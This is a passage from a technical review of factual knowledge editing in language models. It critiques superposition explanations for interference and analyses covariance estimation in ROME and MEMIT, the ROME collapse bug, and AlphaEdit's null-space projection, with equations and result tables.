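To support the third premise, Hu and colleagues took 128 CounterFact facts that all eleven of their models completed correctly. The models were GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, three sizes of Pythia from 1B to 6.9B, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They read each key at the last subject token and estimated C from Wikipedia, which gave 16,256 coefficients between different facts for each layer. Every layer they examined had nonzero coefficients. The values centred on zero with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and the peak was sharper in larger models.

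Hu and colleagues summarised each layer by its kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie close to the centre and a few lie far out, and took high kurtosis to mean weak superposition. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size and to fall from early to late layers. Llama 2 had relatively low kurtosis for its size. They use the toy models to explain the trend across layers, suggesting that early layers process dense syntactic features, which benefit little from superposition, while later layers process sparse semantic ones.

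### Problems with the measurements

Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution, not its width. Suppose 14 of a layer's 16,256 coefficients equal 1 and the rest are zero, which is roughly the pattern in GPT-J's first layer. The kurtosis is then about 1,160, and the squared coefficients add up to 14. If another layer's coefficients follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the kurtosis is 3 and the squares add up to about 1.6. By the kurtosis measure, the layer with normally distributed coefficients has much more superposition, yet its facts disturb each other far less.

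The trend across layers may have a similar cause. In the earliest layers, names with the same last token have nearly identical keys, and these keys become more distinct as attention brings in the rest of the name. A few coefficients near 1 would be enough to raise the kurtosis of the early layers.

Larger models would probably show a sharper peak in any case, because their keys have more dimensions. If two keys with m dimensions are independent draws from the population that C describes, the cosine between them in whitened space is typically about 1/√m. That is 0.018 for GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 dimensions, and 0.008 for GPT-J, with 16,384. By the same calculation, the typical angle in Llama 3 8B is within about half a degree of 90. Whitening would produce much of the clustering around 90 degrees for almost any set of keys, though Hu and colleagues take the clustering as a sign that the model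 represents knowledge as orthogonally as its capacity allows.

The study lacks a baseline from either an untrained network or keys for randomly chosen words. The heavy tails are harder to dismiss, because random directions in thousands of dimensions would not produce them. They show that some pairs of facts have keys that overlap unusually strongly, but they don't explain why those pairs do.

### Overlap without superposition

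If C is built from exactly m or fewer linearly independent keys in m dimensions, whitening makes those keys orthogonal, whatever their original angles. Nonzero coefficients within the preserved set therefore mean only that the keys are linearly dependent. Keys must be linearly dependent once there are more than m of them, and any layer produces more than m different keys after processing a few pages of varied text.

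Edits can interfere even when the features behind those keys are few and orthogonal. Ten features that are each either present or absent give 1,023 different nonzero keys in ten dimensions. If C covers all of these keys equally, an edit to the key that has only feature 1 adds 90 per cent of δ to the value of the key that has features 1 and 2, and −10 per cent of δ to the value of the key that has only feature 2. This interference arises because the layer has far more keys than dimensions.

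If each fact is treated as a feature, then storing more facts than there are dimensions is superposition by definition. Superposition then no longer explains why keys overlap, because it is another name for the overlap. Hu and colleagues come close to this reading when they speak of "knowledge superposition".

Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Checking either condition requires knowing the feature directions, which researchers first have to estimate in a trained network. Hu and colleagues measured angles between whole keys, so their data cannot show whether either condition holds.

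### The pairs with coefficients near 1

The facts with the highest coefficients are the most exposed to an edit. Seven pairs have a coefficient of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer. One consists of two statements about the same subject, the University of Washington. Two have subjects that end in the same country name, such as Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan. The other four have different names that end alike, although one of these pairs, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, also shares a first name.

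The largest coefficients below 1.00 suggest that spelling matters more at this layer than how closely the facts are related, which is the explanation Hu and colleagues propose. Windows 2000 has a coefficient of 0.13 with the Honda S2000, a car, but at most 0.07 with Windows Vista or Windows 95. The Honda CBX, a motorcycle, has a coefficient of 0.10 with the video game Final Fantasy X, and 0.12 in the other direction. Shared final tokens would explain all of these values, but this is an inference from the names' spelling, since the study does not list the tokens.

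In GPT-2 Small, relatedness matters more. Windows 2000 and Windows Vista have a coefficient of 0.68, perhaps because attention runs before the first MLP and can bring the word "Windows" into the key. Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 and Windows Server 2012 share no words but still have a coefficient of 0.65, so shared features are a plausible cause of their overlap.

All of these pairs can be explained without superposition. Superposition would be the natural explanation for high coefficients between subjects that share neither text nor meaning, but no such pairs appear at the top of the lists.

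### From overlap to failed edits

The first premise is correct for values at the edited layer but not for answers, because later layers can absorb a small change in a value. The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect this. In the toy networks, a negative bias followed by a ReLU discards small amounts of interference, and a network that relied on superposition without some similar tolerance would make errors even before an edit.

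The measurements also count against the fourth premise, that interference builds up linearly. Coefficients centred on zero are about as often negative as positive, so their effects can partly cancel. Suppose 100 edits have the same residual δ, and each has a coefficient of 0.01 or −0.01 for some bystander. If all the signs agree, the bystander's value moves by δ, but if the signs are random, it typically moves by about a tenth of δ. The effects would not cancel if the signs lined up with the directions of the residuals, which Hu and colleagues do not test.

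The paper also doesn't connect the coefficients to lost facts. It states that editing Mayakovsky's native language would also change Bukovsky's, but doesn't report trying it. Its kurtosis figures for eight models would have allowed a check of whether models with lower kurtosis tolerate fewer edits, as its explanation predicts, but its only editing experiment used GPT-J.

Later theory has built on the claim without testing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a theorem that no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general when features outnumber dimensions, and that the number of tolerable edits grows with the square root of the dimension. The proof assumes that features are in superposition and nearly orthogonal. In its formula, the ratio α of features to dimensions appears only as 1 − 1/α, so going from two features per dimension to infinitely many merely halves the number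 of tolerable edits. If the formula is right, a modest reduction in superposition would do little to increase that number.

### Experiments that come close

A direct test would vary the amount of superposition, keep the number of facts and the layer width fixed, and measure the damage from the same edits. A similar experiment exists in research on adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition through the sparsity of the features. It reports that superposition and robustness each control the other in these networks. The experimenters could measure superposition exactly only because they chose the features themselves.

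For real networks, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. This would be closer to the definition of superposition than the kurtosis of key overlaps. No published study seems to have applied either measure to fact editing.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changed the training instead. His MLP units have outputs derived from values between 0 and 1, and training penalties push the units to fire rarely and decisively. Each edit added a multiple of a word's embedding to one unit's output column, which makes that word more likely wherever the unit fires. These edits are simpler than ROME edits, but the same algebra applies: the change at each position is proportional to the unit's activation there.

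Oskin compared these units with those of a conventional transformer, at edit strengths that promoted the word equally well. At positions where the edited unit was not firing, the model's predictions changed 184 times less than in the conventional transformer in layers 6 to 8 and 52 times less in layers 9 to 11, but only 1.4 times less in layers 0 to 2. Over all positions, the change was only 1.4 times smaller (a KL divergence of 0.019 against 0.026). The large ratios therefore depend on counting only the positions where the unit is not firing, which favours units that switch off completely.

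The experiment supports the view that less overlap in activations makes edits more local. It does not isolate the effect of superposition, which Oskin did not measure. Superposition probably persisted, since abstract concepts in the deep layers of his model were still spread over many units. Reproducing the effect of one block of units in those layers took about 256 dimensions, compared with 4 at layer 0.

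*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) made similar single-unit edits in several architectures and found a clearer difference in how strong an edit could be before it stopped working than in its side effects. In some units, stronger edits stopped promoting the word and only added damage. The paper attributes this to units that do several unrelated jobs, so that an edit aimed at one job affects all of them. Superposition could produce such units, but so could orthogonal features that do not line up with single units. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two orthogonal feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two units, so both units respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

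Editing through sparse features looks like a more promising test, and the results are impressive. After 1,000 sequential edits on CounterFact, Liu and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Editor | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | SCAN | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | AlphaEdit | 18.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | GRACE | 0.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SCAN | 86.7 | 95.1 |
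| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRACE | 1.0 | 99.8 |

SCAN stores each edit separately, without changing the model's weights, and applies it only when the features active on a new prompt sufficiently match those of the edited fact. GRACE also applies stored edits selectively, based on the distance between hidden states, and it protects unrelated facts even better than SCAN without using sparse features. SCAN's protection of unrelated facts could therefore come entirely from applying edits selectively. The sparse features seem to help SCAN recognise rephrased versions of the edited fact, which GRACE almost always fails to do.

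## Errors in the estimated key covariance

The ROME formula minimizes the total change to the preserved keys' values only if its covariance matrix C is correct. In practice, editors use an estimate, Ĉ, and errors in it make an edit disturb other facts more than the overlap between keys requires.

### How editors obtain C

ROME and MEMIT run the unedited model on 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and record the vectors that enter the down-projection, called keys. Meng and colleagues used 50,000 samples for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts MEMIT's total at about 44 million keys per edited layer, one for each token. Collecting them takes 36 hours for GPT-J on a single GPU. Each method then keeps only the average of kkᵀ, where k is a key, and reuses it for every edit.

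Meng and colleagues assume that a random sample of the layer's inputs on Wikipedia text resembles the keys a model stored in training. Most of the sampled keys come from ordinary words, whereas a fact edit uses the key at the last token of a subject's name. Including the other tokens makes sense because the layer's output matters there too, but it makes a fact's protection depend on how often Wikipedia mentions its subject and how closely its key resembles the keys of other words.

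### What a wrong estimate costs

With an estimated covariance, the row that determines each key's share of δ becomes Ĉ⁻¹k / (kᵀĈ⁻¹k). The edited key still receives exactly δ, whatever Ĉ contains, so a bad estimate does not show up in the success of a ROME edit. It affects only the other keys. Adding up the squared changes over the true set of preserved keys gives:

total squared change = ‖δ‖² · kᵀĈ⁻¹CĈ⁻¹k / (kᵀĈ⁻¹k)²

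To see when this is smallest, let a = C^(½)Ĉ⁻¹k and b = C^(−½)k. The numerator is then ‖a‖², the denominator is (a · b)², and ‖b‖² is the leverage h = kᵀC⁻¹k. If φ is the angle between a and b, the total equals:

‖δ‖² / (h cos²φ)

The disturbance cannot fall below ‖δ‖²/h, and it reaches that minimum when φ = 0, which is the case if Ĉ = C. Any other Ĉ for which Ĉ⁻¹k points in the same direction as C⁻¹k also reaches the minimum for that edit, so the estimate need not be perfect. For example, doubling every entry of Ĉ makes no difference to ROME, though in MEMIT it has the same effect as doubling the weight λ.

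The three keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) illustrate the effect of omitting a key from the sample. With the correct C, an edit to (1, 0) changes the other two values by half of δ each, for a total squared change of ½‖δ‖² to the unedited keys. If the sample text contains nothing like (1, 1), the estimate is the identity matrix and the row becomes (1, 0). The value for (0, 1) then does not change, but the value for (1, 1) changes by the whole of δ, which doubles the total squared change to ‖δ‖².

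Getting the proportions slightly wrong does much less harm, because near the minimum, small errors in Ĉ have a much smaller effect on the total squared change to the unedited keys. If the sample contains the right keys but gives (1, 1) half or twice its proper weight relative to (0, 1), the total rises only from 0.50 to 0.56 times ‖δ‖². Even with a tenth of the proper weight, it is 0.83 times ‖δ‖².

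### Too few sampled keys

Ĉ can be inverted only if it is computed from at least as many linearly independent keys as the key has dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. Choosing ROME's row is equivalent to fitting a regression with m − 1 free coefficients to n sampled keys, where m is the key's dimension. If the keys were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and n > m, the expected total squared change would be (n − 1)/(n − m) times the minimum.

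Gupta and colleagues measured the effect in real models by cutting the sample from 44 million keys to small multiples of the key's dimension. They used MEMIT and EMMET, a version of ROME that can make several edits at once. These are EMMET's scores on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects for 1,000 separate edits, together with the idealised cost:

| Sampled keys ÷ key dimension | Expected change ÷ minimum | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
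|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite value | 49.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 63.6% | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 64.9% | 75.2% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 65.0% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 66.6% | 76.6% | 56.7% |
| Full sample | 1.00 | 65.6% | 77.6% | 59.0% |

The first row shows a broken model. Even on the edited prompts, the new object was more probable than the old one only about half the time, as it would be with random output. In Llama 2 at twice the key's dimension, however, 99.8 per cent of the edits succeeded while the score on neighbouring subjects was still at chance level. There, the wrong covariance damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects without preventing the edit, as the formula predicts.

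In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, specificity recovers quickly as the sample grows. With ten times as many sampled keys as the key has dimensions, about 0.15 per cent of the full sample in GPT-2 XL and 0.37 per cent in GPT-J, specificity was within about a point of the full-sample result, a difference that could well be noise. Results were similar for batches of 1,024 edits, with specificity falling from 74.3 to 73.2 per cent in GPT-J. Llama 2 still lost 2.3 points at this sample size, and at the theoretical minimum its matrices sometimes could not be inverted. Gupta and colleagues suggest that its sampled keys are highly correlated, so each adds less information.

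Sampling error therefore explains very little of the interference that remains with the full sample. Keys from neighbouring words are not independent, but even if every hundred tokens counted as one key, GPT-J's full sample would still contain 27 times as many keys as dimensions, and the idealised excess would be about 4 per cent. Editing with the full sample leaves GPT-J at 77.6 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent for the unedited model in earlier tests, and more Wikipedia text would not close that gap.

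In Llama 2, batch size had a larger effect than any of these reductions that kept the sample above twice the key's dimension. With the full sample, the score was 59.0 per cent for single edits and 82.9 per cent for batches of 16, though the second figure comes from only 160 edits. C was the same in both cases, so the difference must have another cause.

When MEMIT's covariance was estimated from twice as many keys as a key has dimensions, single edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded more often (100 per cent, up from 97.2) and worked on more rephrased prompts, but specificity fell from 71.1 to 67.1 per cent. In the idealised case, a sample of that size makes Ĉ⁻¹ about twice its true value on average, which has the same effect as halving λ. When Meng and colleagues deliberately lowered λ, edits also succeeded more often and specificity fell.

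With a sample size of ten times the key's dimension, MEMIT had higher specificity than with the full sample, scoring 72.8 against 71.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 67.1 against 60.8 per cent in Llama 2. The least-squares argument does not explain why a smaller sample would do better. Gupta and colleagues added a small stabilising term to some of the Llama 2 runs, which may have helped. The total change over Wikipedia keys may also be only loosely related to the answers CounterFact tests. The GPT-J comparison is unusable because the full-sample specificity of 80.3 per cent conflicts with the overall score in the same row, which implies about 70.3.

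These experiments covered single and batch edits, but not sequential edits or general benchmarks. A small error in Ĉ that hardly matters for one edit could matter more if hundreds of edits repeat it.

### Directions that the sample barely covers

Inverting Ĉ turns its smallest entries into the largest, so an error in a rare direction can have a disproportionate effect. In the earlier example, the layer's preserved keys are a hundred copies of (1, 0) and a single (0, 1). Suppose the edited key is instead (1, 0.01), which is almost the same as the common key. ROME's row is then (0.99, 0.99) even with the correct covariance, and every preserved value moves by 99 per cent of δ. The total squared change is 99‖δ‖².

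Now suppose the sample text makes the rare direction look a hundred times weaker than it is, so that Ĉ has diagonal entries 100 and 0.01. The row becomes (0.5, 50). The common keys' values move by only half of δ, but the rare key's value moves by fifty times δ. The total squared change computed with Ĉ is 50‖δ‖², which looks like an improvement, but the true total is 2,525‖δ‖².

The opposite error does little harm. If Ĉ overstates the strength of the rare direction a hundredfold, the total is only 1 per cent above the minimum. This asymmetry favours regularisation, which in its simplest form adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Ĉ before inversion. The added term hardly affects the common directions but prevents the editor from treating changes along the rare ones as harmless.

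Limited numerical precision could also distort the smallest entries. Meng and colleagues collected GPT-J's statistics in 32-bit arithmetic and GPT-NeoX's in 16-bit, the latter from half as many samples. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, specificity fell by 10.8 points in GPT-NeoX and 9.8 in GPT-J. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the coarser statistics, but those statistics did not cause specificity to collapse.

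### Text unlike the facts at risk

Enlarging a Wikipedia sample does not correct for the kinds of text that are rare in Wikipedia. It contains little program code, for instance, so the keys that code produces may lie in directions the sample barely covers. The sample-size experiments do not test for this problem, because a small sample of Wikipedia has the same gaps as a large one.

Lin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing ordinary ROME with a version without C during sequential editing of LLaMA-2-7B. The version without C did markedly worse on general benchmarks, especially TyDiQA (questions in 13 languages), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and MBPP (Python programming). Wikipedia statistics therefore helped preserve even programming ability, perhaps because code and prose share many of the common directions in the key space.

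The order in which abilities failed also suggests that the choice of text is not the main problem. If estimating C from Wikipedia were the main problem, one would expect programming to suffer first. After 20 ROME edits, the score on MBPP, a programming benchmark, was 18.4, against 18.2 before editing, while CommonsenseQA had dropped from 49.6 to 20.6, about what guessing among its five options would give. With MEND, which does not use C, programming failed first. After 10 edits, MBPP was at zero and CommonsenseQA was still at 44.8. This is weak evidence, because the two methods edit different layers and the benchmarks differ in sensitivity.

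A direct test would estimate C from two kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles and code, using the same number of tokens, and then make the same edits with each estimate. Based on the three-key example, the total damage should change, and the damage should also shift towards whichever knowledge the sample leaves out. If the same facts failed with both estimates, the source text would be an unlikely cause.

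### Statistics from before the edits

An editor computes C once, on the unedited model, and reuses it for every edit. Gupta and colleagues note that C stays fixed during editing because it is computed from inputs to the matrix that the editor changes. This is true for ROME, which edits a single layer. The keys at that layer depend only on earlier layers, so the edits don't change the keys for a given text.

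As MEMIT moves up through the layers, it recomputes the keys of the facts it is editing but not the estimated key covariance C. For every edited layer above the lowest, C therefore describes the model as it was before the lower layers were edited. How much this matters depends on how much the keys of ordinary text have changed, which could be very little after one edit and a good deal after thousands.

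In both editors, C also gives no extra weight to facts edited earlier. After an edit changes the Louvre's location, later edits should preserve the new value, but the Louvre's key has the same weight in C as before. This could contribute to the loss of earlier edits that Lin and colleagues observed. After 100 ROME edits, the newest edit succeeded 93 per cent of the time, but the average across all 100 was 52 per cent. MEMIT adds the current batch's keys to C, but drops them before the next batch unless someone changes the code.

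Lin and colleagues also found that the benefit of using C faded after about 20 ROME edits. ROME does not change the keys at its own layer, so outdated statistics cannot be the reason. The lack of weight on earlier edits might contribute, as might the accumulation of changes, since each edit causes some minimum disturbance even with the correct C.

If recomputing C between MEMIT's batches of edits improved specificity after many batches, that would show that outdated statistics contribute to interference. Recomputing C from the full sample would take hours per layer, but Gupta and colleagues report that GPT-J's statistics take only seconds to compute when the number of sampled keys is twice the key's dimension. The runs with and without recomputation would need to use the same small sample, so that sampling error did not differ between them.

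### The "covariance trap"

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* criticizes C for a different reason, arguing that it prevents edits from carrying over to new wordings. The paper studies MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT that gives several new facts about one subject a single target value. The edited models gave the new facts when prompted with the original wording but often failed when the prompt was an instruction or a question.

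The paper explains this with two distances. The tolerance radius is how much random noise can be added to the target value before the model stops giving the new answer. The activation deviation is how much the edit's contribution to the layer's output changes when the prompt changes form. If the deviation exceeds the radius, the model is likely to stop giving the new answer.

| Model | Radius, single fact | Radius, several facts | Deviation with C | Deviation with identity matrix |
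|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.9 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Keys for the same subject differed only slightly between kinds of prompt, with cosines of about 0.84 or higher. The paper argues that C⁻¹ magnifies these small differences when they lie in rare directions, and proposes replacing C with the identity matrix. This brings the average deviation below the radius in Qwen but not in Llama. The much larger change in both models is that the radius shrinks when several facts share one value.

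This is a problem of generalisation, and most of it would remain even with a perfect estimate of the covariance. Least squares treats the key for "Apple" in a question as another key whose value the edit should preserve. Multiplying by C⁻¹ amplifies the features that distinguish the edited key from other keys, including features that depend on the prompt's wording. This amplification can also affect unrelated facts if their keys have large components in the amplified directions, but the paper measured the deviation only for rewordings of the edited facts.

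It argues that C is redundant because keys for different subjects are already nearly orthogonal, with average cosines of 0.04 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama, so an edit without C should hardly affect other subjects. In the accuracy tests, the paper's editor, RoSE, which uses the identity matrix in place of C, kept almost as many unrelated answers as MEMIT-Merge: 63.3 against 63.8 per cent in Qwen, and 64.8 against 65.2 per cent in Llama.

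These differences are small, but so is the damage from either method. The unedited models scored 64.3 and 65.3 per cent. RoSE lowered the score by 1.0 point in Qwen and 0.5 in Llama, while MEMIT-Merge lowered it by 0.5 in Qwen and 0.1 in Llama. The comparison does not isolate the effect of C, because RoSE also searches for its target values differently, averaging over several wordings of each fact. Replacing C with the identity matrix also changes both the shape of C and the weight that the editor gives to old values relative to new ones.

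The result is compatible with the harm Lin and colleagues saw when they removed C. If two keys have the same length and a raw cosine of 0.11, an edit without C adds 11 per cent of δ to the bystander's value. That may not change any answers after one edit. But if the average cosine is above zero because nearly all keys share some common direction, the fractions of δ added to bystanders' values mostly have the same sign, and repeated edits with similar residuals can keep moving a value the same way. The benefit of C would then appear only under sequential editing, which Lin and colleagues tested and *Beyond the Covariance Trap* did not.

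Neither C nor the identity matrix prevented edits from disturbing closely related subjects. The edit to the iPhone 16 changed the answer for the iPhone 11 with either matrix. This suggests that the disturbance comes from the overlap between the two subjects' keys or from later layers, though a more accurate C might still have helped.

### A collapse caused by mismatched keys

Some single ROME edits used to damage the model so badly that it could only repeat one word. The cause was an error in the key, although a badly estimated covariance was an obvious possible explanation because the update formula contains C⁻¹.

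ROME is supposed to use the average key over several random prefixes, k̄, throughout its formula. The published code used k̄ in some places and the key for the prompt without a prefix, kᵘ, in others. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered this independently. The code computed:

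Δ = (v\* − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ)

When both keys are the same, the denominator is the leverage, which is always positive. When they differ, the denominator is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them in whitened space, and it can approach zero. In the three-key layer, suppose that C is correct and k̄ is (1, 0), but kᵘ is (1, 1.9). The denominator drops from 0.667 to 0.033 and the row becomes (20, −10). The edit still adds exactly δ for kᵘ, but it changes the values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) by 20δ, −10δ and 10δ.

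Yang and colleagues compared edits that caused collapse with 1,000 ordinary ones. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for the ordinary ones. Only the ratio of these figures matters, because rescaling C changes both. The numerators differed by a factor of about two. In GPT-J, the denominators were 0.04 and 12.78.

They then used k̄ everywhere and left the rest of the method unchanged. The effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was dramatic. These are the worst values among the edits that had caused collapse:

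| Model | Unedited | Original code | Consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

The error was present in every edit but disastrous in only a few. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all of the disastrous edits had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token cannot attend to any earlier words, and its keys differ sharply from those of later tokens. Yang and colleagues found that the first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same unusual keys, and that adding random text before the problematic subjects made their keys normal. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 normally avoid the problem because their tokenisers insert a start marker before the text, but they also collapsed when the marker was removed. Llama 2's own 21 collapse cases instead had subjects that ended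 in a full stop, and the study does not explain why these caused collapse.

Using consistent keys removed the damage but at first seemed to remove the edits too. Only 5.2 per cent of these edits succeeded in GPT-2 XL, because the test prompts placed the subject first while the edit used a key from the middle of a text. When Yang and colleagues added a random prefix to the test prompts, success rose to 100 per cent in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3 per cent in Llama 2. However, few of the edits carried over to rephrased prompts, with success at only 16.9 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

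Gupta and colleagues also measured specificity on neighbouring subjects. Over 5,000 single edits to GPT-J, consistent use of the averaged key raised it from 75.8 to 80.6 per cent, which suggests that the mismatch had caused some ordinary interference as well as the rare collapses. In GPT-2 XL, specificity rose only from 75.8 to 76.4 per cent. The improvement in GPT-J may also be smaller than it looks, because the original evaluation of ROME reported 78.9 per cent for that model, not 75.8.

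The repair did not stop the gradual decline under sequential editing. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the original code had a success rate of 62.4 per cent and a specificity of 52.1 per cent. Using the averaged key consistently raised success to 97.9 per cent but specificity to only 59.5 per cent. Using the key without a prefix throughout gave 99.9 per cent success and 52.6 per cent specificity. The mismatched keys therefore explain the sudden collapses and much of the loss of earlier edits, but most of the damage to neighbouring facts after thousands of edits has another cause.

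## Null-space projection as a test of the covariance explanation

ROME and MEMIT limit how much an edit changes the values of the preserved keys, but they don't reduce that change to zero. If the remaining change is what damages other facts, an editor that eliminates it should stop the damage. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents an editor designed to do this.

Null-space projection would be a strong test of the covariance explanation. If the edited layer returns its old output for every token of a text, the later layers receive their old inputs, and the model's predictions for that text cannot change. The edit could then damage predictions only for texts that mention the edited subject or have keys that the sample does not represent.

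After thousands of edits, AlphaEdit scores much better than MEMIT. This confirms the covariance explanation only if the projection keeps the preserved values constant and also causes the better scores. Experiments published in 2026 cast doubt on both conditions.

### How AlphaEdit computes an edit

If K₀ is the matrix of preserved keys, then C = K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors of C are orthogonal directions in key space. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the preserved keys' squared components along its eigenvector, so a small eigenvalue means that the preserved keys have only small components in that direction.

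AlphaEdit discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above a threshold and uses the others as the columns of a matrix Û. Multiplying a key by the projector P = ÛÛᵀ removes its components in the discarded directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

AlphaEdit then permits only updates of the form ΔP. Because the projection is supposed to protect the preserved keys, Fang and colleagues drop MEMIT's penalty on changes to their values. They add a penalty on the size of the update, with weight λ, and a history term that penalises changes to the values of facts edited earlier. With edited keys K₁, residuals R and earlier edited keys Kₚ, the problem is:

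minimise ‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The solution, which AlphaEdit adds to W, is:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

In the published formula, λ is 1. The projector depends only on the preserved keys, so AlphaEdit computes it once and reuses it for every edit.

For a single edit with no history, the update simplifies to δ(Pk)ᵀ/(λ + ‖Pk‖²). A bystander with key kⱼ then receives this share of δ:

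(Pkᵢ · Pkⱼ) / (λ + ‖Pkᵢ‖²)

This plays the same role as the interference coefficient in ROME, but the overlap is between the two projected keys.

### What the guarantee covers

If Û contains only eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is exactly zero, then PK₀ = 0 and the update leaves the value of every preserved key unchanged. Suppose every preserved key is (1, 0) and the edited key is (1, 1). The projector keeps only the second component. With λ close to zero, the update's row is approximately (0, 1), so the edited key receives nearly all of δ and the preserved keys receive none.

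In the same example, AlphaEdit could not edit the key (1, 0), because P reduces it to zero. In general, AlphaEdit cannot edit a key that the projection protects completely. AlphaEdit succeeds on nearly all the CounterFact facts it is given, so their keys must have components outside the protected directions. The keys of CounterFact's neighbouring subjects presumably do too, which leaves them open to interference.

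The guarantee also does not protect other facts about the edited subject, because their keys are nearly identical to the edited fact's key. For example, in *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed Sharifah Mazlina's occupation from explorer to music professor as part of a series of AlphaEdit edits. After the series, the model gave her citizenship as Iran instead of Malaysia. Another edit in the series may have caused the error, but even an exact null space would not have prevented it.

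### Why the exact null space is empty in practice

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, as one would expect when the sample has far more keys than each key has dimensions. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector, and an editor confined to it could not change anything.

The threshold avoids this problem by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues report a threshold of 0.01, while Liu and colleagues cite 0.02. If AlphaEdit stores C as an average over keys, as ROME and MEMIT do, a threshold of 0.02 allows edits in every direction where the preserved keys have an average squared component below 0.02.

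In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead call the accumulated matrix of preserved and edited keys rank-deficient. This seems to contradict the claim of full rank, but the difference is probably numerical. They warn that rounding errors are larger than the smallest singular values. Such values are indistinguishable from zero in computation, even if the matrix has full rank in exact arithmetic.

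A direction that is almost empty on average can still be very important for a few keys. The layer in the earlier example has a hundred preserved copies of the key (1, 0) and a single (0, 1). The average squared components are 0.99 and 0.0099, so a threshold of 0.02 treats the second direction as empty. With this approximate projection, an edit to (1, 1), again with λ close to zero, leaves the common keys' values unchanged but moves the rare key's value by the whole of δ. The total squared change is ‖δ‖², slightly more than ROME's 0.99‖δ‖².

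The formula also gives an upper limit on the leak from a single edit. Averaged over the preserved keys, the squared change in value cannot exceed:

τ‖δ‖² × ‖Pk‖² / (λ + ‖Pk‖²)²

where τ is the threshold. Whatever the length of Pk, this is at most τ‖δ‖²/(4λ). With τ = 0.02 and λ = 1, preserved values move by at most 7 per cent of the length of δ (as a root mean square). That is small, but sequential editing repeats it. If 2,000 edits each leaked the maximum, with residuals of equal length, the preserved values would move by about 3 times the length of δ if the leaks had unrelated directions, and by about 141 times if they all pointed the same way. The history term and a larger λ both reduce these figures.

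### AlphaEdit's scores and their reproduction

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models, and Fang and colleagues (2025) give the full results in the conference version. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit runs with the official code, making the edits in batches of 100. These are the CounterFact scores in per cent, where "success" is the share of edited prompts on which the new object is more probable than the old one:

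| | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, unedited | 89.5 | 83.1 | 78.5 |
| Specificity, MEMIT | 51.6 | 63.6 | 60.5 |
| Specificity, AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| Specificity, AlphaEdit reproduced | 69.0 | 75.7 | 66.1 |
| Success, MEMIT | 65.7 | 98.6 | 94.7 |
| Success, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Success, AlphaEdit reproduced | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

The reproduction closely matches these scores and those for rephrased prompts, so AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is unlikely to come from a lucky run. But even with AlphaEdit, specificity fell by 8 to 22 points, so the projection did not stop the damage to neighbouring subjects.

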